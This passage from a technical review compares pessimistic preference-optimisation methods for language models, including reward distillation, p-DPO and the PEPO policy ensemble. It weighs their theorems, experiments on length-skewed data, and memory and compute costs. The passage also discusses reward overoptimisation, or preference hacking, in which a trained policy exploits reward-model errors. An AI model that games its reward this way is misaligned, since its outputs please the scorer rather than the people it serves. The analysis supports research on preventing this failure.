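Let $\pi_i$ be the optimal policy for the $i$-th reward model. Substituting the DPO formula for the reward shows that the penalised advantage of $\pi_i$ equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_i)$. Their theorem therefore reduces the problem to choosing the $\pi_i$ with the smallest divergence from the reference policy.

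The proof swaps the maximum and the minimum, which requires a convex set of reward functions, as with DPO+SFT. The theorem is stated for a finite list of reward functions, for which it can fail. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B 50% each, one reward model scores them 1 and 0, and the other scores them 0 and 1. The safest policy is the reference policy, with an advantage of zero under both reward models. At $\beta = 0.1$, the theorem's policy gives one of the two responses almost all the time, which is 0.5 worse than the reference under the reward model that favours the other response. Adding the average of the two reward models to the set would fix this example.

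In training, Fisch and colleagues minimise

$$\min_i\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r_i) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta).$$

This method takes the minimum over losses, whereas the minimum rule for reward ensembles takes it over scores, so the policy only has to match whichever reward model it fits best on the current batch. The KL term, which runs in the opposite direction to the usual penalty and averages over the reference policy's responses, makes the method cautious by penalising the drift that the DPO loss doesn't measure. This term is 0.32, 0.59 and 2.17 for the three policies that had the same DPO loss but gave the untested response C 10%, 44% and 91% of the probability.

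Fisch and colleagues also add the KL term to ordinary DPO and call the result p-DPO. Apart from a constant, this term is the average of $-\log\pi_\theta$ over the reference policy's responses. p-DPO is therefore the DPO+SFT loss with the reference policy's responses as the baseline.

### Tests on data with a skewed length pattern

The main experiment used PaLM-2-XS, a small Google model, to summarise Reddit posts. Fisch and colleagues trained an "oracle" reward model on human preferences, relabelled every pair with it, and later used it to score the trained policies. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs. They selected training sets of 30,000 pairs each, varying the share of pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%.

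They compared DPO and IPO with four methods: p-DPO, distillation from one reward model, the same distillation with the KL term added, and distillation from an ensemble. The ensemble had five reward models, trained on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time. They tuned each method's main settings on validation data, trying seven values of $\beta$ for the DPO variants.

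When longer summaries won at most half the time, every distillation method beat DPO and IPO ($p < 0.01$), and the ensemble generally did best. When they won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. p-DPO had no advantage over the distillation methods, so the scores seem to matter more than the KL term.

The ensemble worked because the researchers knew that length was the problem and deliberately varied it across the subsets used to train the reward models. When the training data favoured short summaries, the policy mostly ended up matching reward models from the subsets that favoured long ones, which were closer to the oracle's preferences. An ensemble of checkpoints from the training of a single reward model brought no gain.

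The experiment also provides limited evidence about wrong labels and length bias. It tested unrepresentative data, since the skew came from the choice of pairs and every label agreed with the oracle. The hard cases were those with too many short winners, whereas the usual complaint about length is that labels overrate padding. Testing for that would require a judge that doesn't share the labels' preference for padding, but here the same oracle labelled the pairs and scored the results.

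On Anthropic's helpfulness data, which was not deliberately skewed, the gains nearly vanished. With a version of Google's Gemini as the judge, the ensemble beat the starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, a single distilled reward model did so in 65.6%, and DPO in 64.2%. In direct comparisons, the ensemble beat DPO 49.7% to 46.9%, and the single-model version tied with it at 48.2% each. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (2025), which presents a rival approach, says earlier pessimistic methods, including this one, had "only modest success in standard settings", which seems fair.

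### An ensemble of policies

Barla and colleagues designed PEPO for datasets whose responses come from unknown sources, where the guarantee for $\chi$PO breaks down. They split the preference pairs into $L$ separate parts and train one policy on each, as a set of LoRA adapters on a shared model. Each policy minimises

$$-\log\sigma(m + \lambda),$$

which is the DPO loss with a small positive shift $\lambda$. The shift makes the policy slightly less eager. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the value in the main experiments, a pair's weight at the start of training is 0.475 instead of 0.5. With unlimited labels and a true gap of 1, the margin settles at about 0.96. On a pair with a single label the margin can still grow without limit, so this loss has no finite target of the kind that distillation provides.

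Most of the caution comes from how PEPO combines the policies. Each policy has an implicit reward, and PEPO gives every response the lowest of these. Putting that reward into the formula for the optimal policy cancels the reference policy, and what remains is

$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \min_{\ell}\; \pi_\ell(y\mid x)\,e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)}.$$

A response gets a high probability only if every member gives it one. The factor with $\zeta_\ell$ puts the members on a common zero point, which reward ensembles also need. Here $\zeta_\ell$ is the average log-ratio that member $\ell$ gives to the responses to the same prompt in the other members' data.

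The three ensemble members in the table are the policies that have the same DPO loss, and the data contain only comparisons of A with B.

| | A | B | C (untested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Member 2 | 50% | 6% | 44% |
| Member 3 | 8% | 1% | 91% |
| Average of all three | 46% | 6% | 48% |
| Minimum, members 1 and 2 only | 75% | 9% | 15% |
| Minimum, all three | 42% | 5% | 53% |
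| Minimum with the zero-point factor, all three | 80% | 10% | 10% |

With two members, the plain minimum cuts C to 15%. Adding the third makes the result worse, because this member gives A so little probability that the minimum suppresses the good response as well. The zero-point factor corrects for this by comparing C with the responses that the data cover. No version of the rule helps if all the members give too much probability to C.

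### Generating a response

The formula can't be evaluated directly, because rescaling the minimums requires a sum over all possible responses. PEPO can avoid the sum with *rejection sampling*. It draws a response from one member, accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that member's probability, and tries again if the response is rejected. If we leave out the zero-point factor, the acceptance rate is the sum of the minimums. For the three members in the table that is 0.19, or about five attempts per answer.

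Long responses are much less likely to be accepted. If the least favourable member gives each token just 5% less probability than the member that wrote it, a 200-token response has a 1 in 29,000 chance of acceptance. Barla and colleagues found that the acceptance rate fell towards zero during training, and that the sampler kept reaching its limit of about 16 attempts. Replacing the minimum with the members' average probability minus a tenth of its standard deviation raised the acceptance rate to about 80%, but this rule is far less cautious.

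For their large experiments they therefore apply the rule one token at a time. For each possible next token, this version takes the lowest probability that any member gives it, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one. It needs no rejections and drops the zero-point factor.

Barla and colleagues argue that the token-level version is even more pessimistic, because a sum of per-token minimums can't exceed the minimum of the sums. This is true of the worst-case reward, but rescaling at every step undoes part of the pessimism. Suppose all members give the opening words A and B 50% each. They agree on how to continue after A, but after B the minimum probabilities of the continuations add up to only 0.2. Under the rule for whole responses, B gets $0.1/(0.5+0.1)$, or 17%. The token-level version still gives B 50%, because the later disagreement doesn't affect how the opening words are rescaled.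 Barla and colleagues treat the two kinds of rescaling as the same in their proof for the token-level version, so the guarantee doesn't carry over as stated.

### What the theorem promises

For the original rule, the main theorem bounds the suboptimality gap by a quantity of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\,e^{R}\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^2\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of prompts, $|\mathcal A|$ the number of possible responses, $R$ the reward range, $\delta$ the permitted failure probability and $n$ the number of pairs. The bound depends only on single-policy coverage, measured against whatever source produced the data. The algorithm doesn't need to know that source, and developers don't need to know the coverage coefficient to set $\beta$. With a large enough $\beta$ and a stricter form of coverage, the gap can shrink as fast as $1/n$. (The proof squares an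 error proportional to $e^R$ but keeps only one factor of it, so the root should probably contain $e^{2R}$.)

The theorem is limited to a *tabular* setting, in which prompts and responses form finite lists and the policy can set each probability separately. The number of pairs needed grows with the square of the number of responses. For $\chi$PO in the same setting, it grows only linearly, and $\chi$PO's theorem also covers general policy classes. Barla and colleagues call a guarantee for general policies with an unknown data source the most important open question.

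In the theorem, pessimism comes from a shift $\lambda$ that depends on how many times each pair was compared. If a response won $k$ of $N$ comparisons, the ensemble member learns the margin for $k$ wins out of $N+2$, as if the response had lost two more times. This lowers the margin from 1.10 to 0 for three wins out of four, but only from 1.10 to 0.92 for 30 out of 40. The formula makes sense only for repeated comparisons, since the shift is infinite when each pair has a single label. The experiments use a constant shift.

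The proof also seems to have a gap for the responses that pessimism is meant to handle. If a member's data contain no comparison of C with A, the proof uses 0 wins out of 2, the lowest possible value. But the loss then has no term for that pair, and the paper calls the learnt preference arbitrary in this case. Every member could minimise its loss and still favour C, and the minimum rule would then favour it too. The theorem appears to need the further condition that members give low values to responses missing from their data.

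### Sixteen members or two?

The theorem prescribes the ensemble size as

$$L = \left\lceil \tfrac{7}{2}\log\frac{|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|^2}{\delta}\right\rceil.$$

The proof requires that, for each preference, at least one ensemble member underestimates it. It bounds the probability that all $L$ members overestimate a given preference by $e^{-2L/7}$, then sums this bound over every prompt and pair of responses. Even with one prompt, two responses and a 5% failure probability, $L$ is 16. For one prompt with 100-token responses and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, $L$ is more than 7,000.

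Barla and colleagues tried ensembles of two, three and four members. With three, the proof bounds the chance that all members overestimate a preference at 42%, which is a weak guarantee. More members would not have helped, because each of the $L$ members learns from only $1/L$ of the pairs. Two members worked best for the 7-billion-parameter models, and adding more lowered their win rates. In a small simulation with 20 possible responses, three worked best. The theory also favours using the fewest members that ensure pessimism, but Barla and colleagues did not use its formula to choose two or three.

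### Results on UltraFeedback

DPO's win rates fell after the first few passes, while token-level PEPO's rose and then levelled off when it had enough members (two for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for Llama). This is the clearest evidence in PEPO's favour, but part of the difference may come from each member's smaller dataset. With three members, each adapter takes only a third as many training steps per pass as DPO, which could delay a decline. Testing one member on its own would show how much the minimum rule adds.

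The table compares the pessimistic methods, each at its best pass. Win rates are against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge.

| Model | PEPO | $\chi$PO | DPO+SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (8B) | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral (7B) | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

PEPO's leads are larger than the sampling error of about 1.5 points per figure, but the comparison somewhat favours it. The best pass was chosen on the test prompts, each method had one random seed, and the paper lists several ensemble sizes for PEPO but only one setting for each other method. The DPO+SFT runs were trained to imitate both the rejected and the preferred responses, as an estimate of the data source, so DPO+SFT may have done worse than it would have with its usual baseline.

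Barla and colleagues tested the claim about unknown data sources more directly in a simulation with three possible responses. The best response made up 93% of the data. When the reference policy matched the data, PEPO and $\chi$PO both beat DPO. They then used a reference policy that gave the best response a probability of only 0.025%. $\chi$PO avoided that response as if the data covered it poorly, although the data covered it well. PEPO still found it, given enough pairs.

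### What the ensemble leaves unsolved

PEPO produces a sampling procedure rather than a trained model. Every ensemble member has to process each token, so generation is slower than with DPO. There is also no single set of weights to train further, though this matters less if preference training is the last stage. Developers could fine-tune one model on PEPO's answers, but nobody has shown that this model would keep PEPO's resistance to overoptimisation.

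The members also share a base model, a reference policy and a source of labels, so they are likely to share many errors, as the members of reward ensembles do. PEPO doesn't correct for wrong labels or length bias. The reported win rates aren't adjusted for length, so readers can't tell from them whether PEPO's answers got longer.

An isolated wrong label has a mixed effect. Only one member is trained on it, so if that member gives the worse response too high a probability, the others can keep the ensemble's probability down. But the same member also gives the better response too low a probability, and the ensemble inherits this error because it takes the minimum across members.

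### Disagreement as a warning

Barla and colleagues suggest that the members' disagreement could also be used to let the model answer "I do not know" if rejection sampling fails too many times. *Soft Specialists (2026)* studies a related idea with ten DPO-trained adapters. Each adapter answers every prompt 12 times, and the study measures how much the adapters' refusal rates differ. The prompts include harmful requests and harmless ones that look suspicious.

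Ensemble disagreement can also be used during training. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* uses an ensemble to estimate how uncertain each preference is, then reduces the gradient from uncertain pairs. This targets mislabelled and ambiguous pairs, which PEPO doesn't address, but the paper tests the method only on GPT-2 Medium, a small, old model.

All these uses assume that ensemble members disagree more when they are wrong. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models? (2026)* offers some support. Its five preference models judged 37,614 held-out pairs from UltraFeedback. The variance of their predicted probabilities averaged 0.0100 on pairs where the ensemble contradicted a synthetic oracle and 0.0057 where it agreed, which correspond to standard deviations of about 10 and 7.5 percentage points. This difference is small, so a threshold strict enough to catch most of the errors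 would probably also flag many correct judgements.

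## What does each approach cost, and how do the guarantees compare?

Each method takes memory and computing time for training and for finding good settings, and some also need extra computation whenever the finished model answers a question. Adapters and shared networks have greatly reduced the resources needed to train ensembles of reward models, so the number of models is no longer a good guide to the total resources required.

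### Memory

An 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 16 GB, so five full reward models of that size would fill the 80 GB of memory on one of the A100 cards that Barla and colleagues used for PEPO.

PPO normally needs four networks: the policy, the reference policy, a reward model and a *value network*, which learns during training to predict the reward an unfinished response will receive. The table includes only weights and is based on 8 billion parameters per network.

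| Approach | What developers train | Weights in memory during policy training | Work per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO and its corrected losses | Policy | 32 GB | One pass |
| SimPO | Policy | 16 GB | One pass |
| PPO, one reward model | Reward model, policy, value network | 64 GB | One pass |
| PPO, five full reward models | Five reward models, policy, value network | 128 GB | One pass |
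| PPO, five reward adapters on one body | Five adapters, policy, value network | About 65 GB | One pass |
| PPO, five reward heads on one body | Body with five heads, policy, value network | 64 GB | One pass |
| Distillation from five reward models | Five reward models, policy | 32 GB | One pass |
| PEPO, four members | Four adapters | About 17 GB | Four passes |

Each adapter in the PEPO experiments adds 0.5% to 1.5% to the parameter count, or 80 to 240 MB for an 8B model. Five reward adapters on one shared body therefore need 16.4 to 17.2 GB, instead of the 80 GB that five full models would need. A linear head is smaller, at about 8 KB for a network with 4,096 features. Developers can also use smaller reward models. Five with a billion parameters each take up 10 GB.

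Distillation needs no more memory than DPO while the policy trains, because the reward models can score the fixed pairs beforehand. Barla and colleagues likewise computed the log-probabilities from DPO's reference policy once and stored them, which removes SimPO's memory advantage.

Weights are only part of the memory that training needs. Training every parameter with the usual Adam optimiser takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB for an 8B network, not counting the intermediate results of each pass. PPO trains two such networks and holds two frozen ones, so it needs 288 GB. Going from one reward model to five raises this to 352 GB, an increase of 22%. Training DPO with an adapter instead of updating the whole network cuts its total from 144 GB to about 18 GB.

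### Training time

As a rough estimate, a forward pass over a response takes one unit of computation and a backward pass takes two. DPO then needs four units per response, three for the policy and one for the reference policy. SimPO needs three, which is 25% less and close to the reduction of roughly 20% that Meng and colleagues measured on eight H100 GPUs. If DPO computes the reference log-probabilities once and stores them, four passes through the data take 13 units per response, compared with 12 for SimPO.

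With one reward model, PPO takes about nine units of computation per response: three each to update the policy and the value network, and one each for generation, the reference policy and the reward model. Five reward models bring this to 13. But PPO often reuses each batch, and with four updates per batch, as in the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, the total is 27 units with one reward model and 31 with five, an increase of only 15%. The extra reward models probably increase the running time by even less, because generation is slow for the amount of computation it takes.

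Training the reward models also takes compute. Ahmed and colleagues gave each of their three full reward models three passes through the data, nine in total, while their network with three heads needed only one. When they cut the full models to one pass each, the ensemble no longer prevented overoptimisation. Ahmed and colleagues claim "tremendous savings" in memory and time, which these counts make plausible, but they publish no measurements of either.

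Barla and colleagues report that one pass through UltraFeedback with an 8B model took 3.61 hours with a single adapter and 0.90 hours with four. They describe DPO as slower to train by a factor equal to the number of adapters, but the four adapters ran on four GPUs, so both versions used about 3.6 GPU-hours. DPO could also spread its data over four GPUs. With a 34B model and four adapters, a pass took about 4 hours, or 16 GPU-hours.

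### Paying again for every answer

PEPO's larger computational burden comes after training, because every ensemble member has to process every token. Generating and judging answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts took about 1.25 hours on an A100 with the token-level rule. Exact rejection sampling took about 80 hours, or six minutes per prompt.

The softer version of rejection sampling, based on the members' average, took around 4 hours. The paper describes this as eight times slower than the token-level rule, but that figure seems to be based on the rule's 30-minute time on a faster GPU. Compared with the rule's A100 time, the softer version is about three times slower. It needed only 1.2 attempts per answer, so repeated attempts can't explain most of the extra time.

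This slower version had the highest win rate after one pass of training on Llama, while DPO was the fastest. Barla and colleagues chose the token-level rule as the best compromise. A reward ensemble used in PPO needs no compute after training, because developers can then discard it. With best-of-$n$ selection, they have to keep the ensemble, and the policy generates $n$ responses to every prompt.

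### The cost of choosing settings

DPO has one main setting, $\beta$. SimPO has two, a differently scaled $\beta$ and the target margin $\gamma$ (*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, 2025). DPO-COV has four: $\beta$, $\lambda$ for label noise, $\eta$ for pessimism and $\omega$ for length. Chen and colleagues fixed $\beta$ and searched over the other three.

Trying three values for each of these three settings means running 27 combinations, which takes about 195 GPU-hours at 3.61 GPU-hours per pass and two passes per run. Also trying three values of $\beta$ raises the total to 585 GPU-hours, compared with 22 for searching over $\beta$ in ordinary DPO. Training five reward models with adapters for two passes each would take about 36 GPU-hours, assuming a pass takes as long as it does for DPO. A thorough search for DPO-COV's settings can therefore take more GPU-hours than training the ensemble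 it is meant to replace, although PPO's settings also need a search.

The search also needs a reliable measure of success. Chen and colleagues used held-out preference pairs, which are cheap but can guide only some of the choices:

- **Label noise ($\lambda$).** Random flips leave the ranking of settings intact on average but shrink the differences. With 25% of labels flipped, true accuracies of 70% and 72% appear as 60% and 61%, so telling them apart takes about four times as many pairs.
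- **Pessimism ($\eta$).** As with early stopping, held-out pairs reveal little about untested responses.
- **Length ($\omega$).** If annotators favour long answers, so do the held-out labels, and the search will choose too small a penalty.

Chen and colleagues report the same $\eta$ and $\omega$ for DPO-COV on the original labels, on the labels with 25% flipped and in online training, although their theorem requires a larger $\eta$ as corruption increases. Either the same values were best in all three settings or the search wasn't sensitive enough to find better ones.

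Accuracy on held-out pairs is a somewhat more direct measure for SimPO than for DPO. SimPO's reward is the response's average log-probability, so a correct ranking means the model gives the preferred response a higher probability per token. DPO can rank a pair correctly while still giving the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO agreed with held-out labels more often than DPO.

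A judge can compare generated answers in place of held-out pairs, but this adds random error. The win rates in the PEPO paper have standard errors of about 1.5 percentage points. If 27 settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best would still appear about 3 points better than the average. Many of the published gains over DPO are no larger than that, so the final comparison needs prompts that weren't used to choose the setting.

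Developers who use an ensemble must choose its size, source of diversity and degree of caution. PEPO is fairly easy to tune because changing its shift $\lambda$ made little difference, so the main new setting is the number of members. But trying each size requires a new split of the data and new adapters. With a reward ensemble whose members all learnt from the same pairs, developers can test smaller sizes by leaving members out, though with PPO they must still retrain the policy each time. The length of reward-model training also matters, as the failure of Ahmed and colleagues' one-pass ensemble shows.

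### The guarantees side by side

In the table, $n$ is the number of preference pairs. Rates are for the suboptimality gap unless stated otherwise, and they omit logarithmic factors.

| Method | Fault covered | Main assumptions | Rate | Needed in advance | Is the tested algorithm the analysed one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | Random label flips | Log-linear policy, all-policy coverage | $1/\sqrt n$ | Flip rate | Same loss, but with full networks |
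| R3M | A limited number of arbitrary label errors | Errors grow more slowly than $n$ | $1/\sqrt n$ for reward error if the number of errors is fixed | Nothing about the errors | No, the theorem's penalty makes every noise term zero |
| DPO+SFT | Overoptimisation | Convex reward class, single-policy coverage | $1/\sqrt n$ | A baseline policy that the data cover | Same loss, but networks don't form a convex class |
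| $\chi$PO | Overoptimisation | Policy class contains the optimum, single-policy coverage | $1/\sqrt n$ | Probabilities under the data source, reward range | Mostly not, since most runs soften the penalty |
| DPO-COV, offline | Overoptimisation with little label corruption | Convex reward class, single-policy coverage | $1/\sqrt n$ if total corruption is of order $\log n$ | Total corruption, reward range, length penalty | Only if $\lambda = 0.7$ and rewards span less than 0.85 |
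| PEPO | Overoptimisation | Finite lists of prompts and responses, single-policy coverage | $1/\sqrt n$, or $1/n$ with a large $\beta$ | Number of prompts and responses | No, it uses a token-level rule, a constant shift and too few members |
| Worst case over a confidence set | Overoptimisation | Reward class contains the true reward, single-policy coverage | $1/\sqrt n$ | Size of the set | No, practical ensembles use a few networks instead |
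| Distillation from one reward model | None in finite data | Exact reward model, all pairs of responses | None | Nothing further | No, it trains only on pairs in the data |
| Mean, minimum or variance penalty over a few reward models | None proved | | | | |

The methods for length bias have no row because none of them, including DPO-COV, has a proof that it removes the bias. The squared-error variant of $\chi$PO is the best candidate for a guarantee against two faults at once.

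The rates look alike because they leave out how each bound depends on coverage. When developers don't know the coverage coefficient, PEPO needs ten times as many pairs if the coefficient is ten times larger, and $\chi$PO needs a hundred times as many. For DPO+SFT, Barla and colleagues give two figures, which imply a hundred times and ten thousand times as many pairs. The smaller figure is right if the pairs come from the baseline policy, because the coefficient in the DPO+SFT bound compares average errors and so is at most the square root of the coverage coefficient that PEPO uses.

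Despite this advantage, PEPO's bound has a worse dependence on the number of possible responses. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a coverage coefficient of 2, PEPO's bound is better only up to about 40 possible responses, ignoring constants and logarithms. The threshold falls to about 15 if PEPO's bound should contain $e^{2R}$, as its proof suggests. A language model can write far more responses than that, so PEPO's theorem shows that pessimism is possible without knowing the data source, but is little help in estimating how much data a language model needs.

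### Are ensembles costly and without guarantees?

Chen and colleagues know of only one earlier method that addresses all three faults, reward ensembles. They motivate DPO-COV by saying that these ensembles need a lot of computation and have no guarantee of how well the result generalises.

The objection that reward models need too many resources holds when there are several full-sized ones, mainly because of the memory they use and the computation needed to train them. It is much weaker for ensembles that share a body, such as the three-headed network of Ahmed and colleagues. PEPO also needs few resources to train, but many to run.

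The complaint that guarantees are missing still holds for the ensembles that developers can easily build. Coste, Eisenstein, Ahmed and their colleagues offer experimental evidence for cautious scoring, but no bound on the learned policy's quality. Confidence-set results from 2023 already provided guarantees for some forms of pessimism over many reward functions, and PEPO now has a limited theorem for an ensemble.

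DPO-COV has a finite-sample bound and takes little more compute per run than DPO. But neither DPO-COV nor a reward ensemble has a guarantee that applies to a real language model trained on ordinary human labels, so DPO-COV's advantage over the ensemble is smaller than its bound suggests.

### Direct comparisons and current practice

A fair comparison would give both families the same preference pairs and the same total budget, including reward-model training, generation and tuning. The main experiments instead compare methods within one family. Coste, Eisenstein, Ahmed and their colleagues compare reward ensembles with single reward models, while Chen, Barla and their colleagues compare DPO-type methods with one another.

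Some experiments compare methods with and without a reward model, but they don't match compute. DPO beat PPO in the original DPO paper, and rDPO beat PPO with a similarly corrected reward model. However, the tasks were easy, the models were small, and PPO's results depend heavily on tuning. Fisch and colleagues come closest to testing a reward model ensemble against DPO on the same preference pairs, but they use distillation instead of reinforcement learning, and their ensemble's lead on ordinary helpfulness data was small.

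Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) write in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that RLHF remains dominant for alignment, despite DPO's lower cost. They also say that DPO can match or exceed PPO on sentiment control and summarisation, the same kinds of task as in the original DPO paper. A survey is weaker evidence of what developers do than their own training reports, and the label RLHF doesn't show whether they use one reward model or several.

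The survey also describes *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which needs no reward model because a program checks the final answer or runs the model's code. Combined with GRPO, which needs no value network, it keeps only the policy and a reference policy in memory. That takes the same 32 GB as DPO, although the policy still has to generate responses throughout training. It works only where a program can check the answer, so it can't replace preference labels for qualities such as tone or helpfulness.
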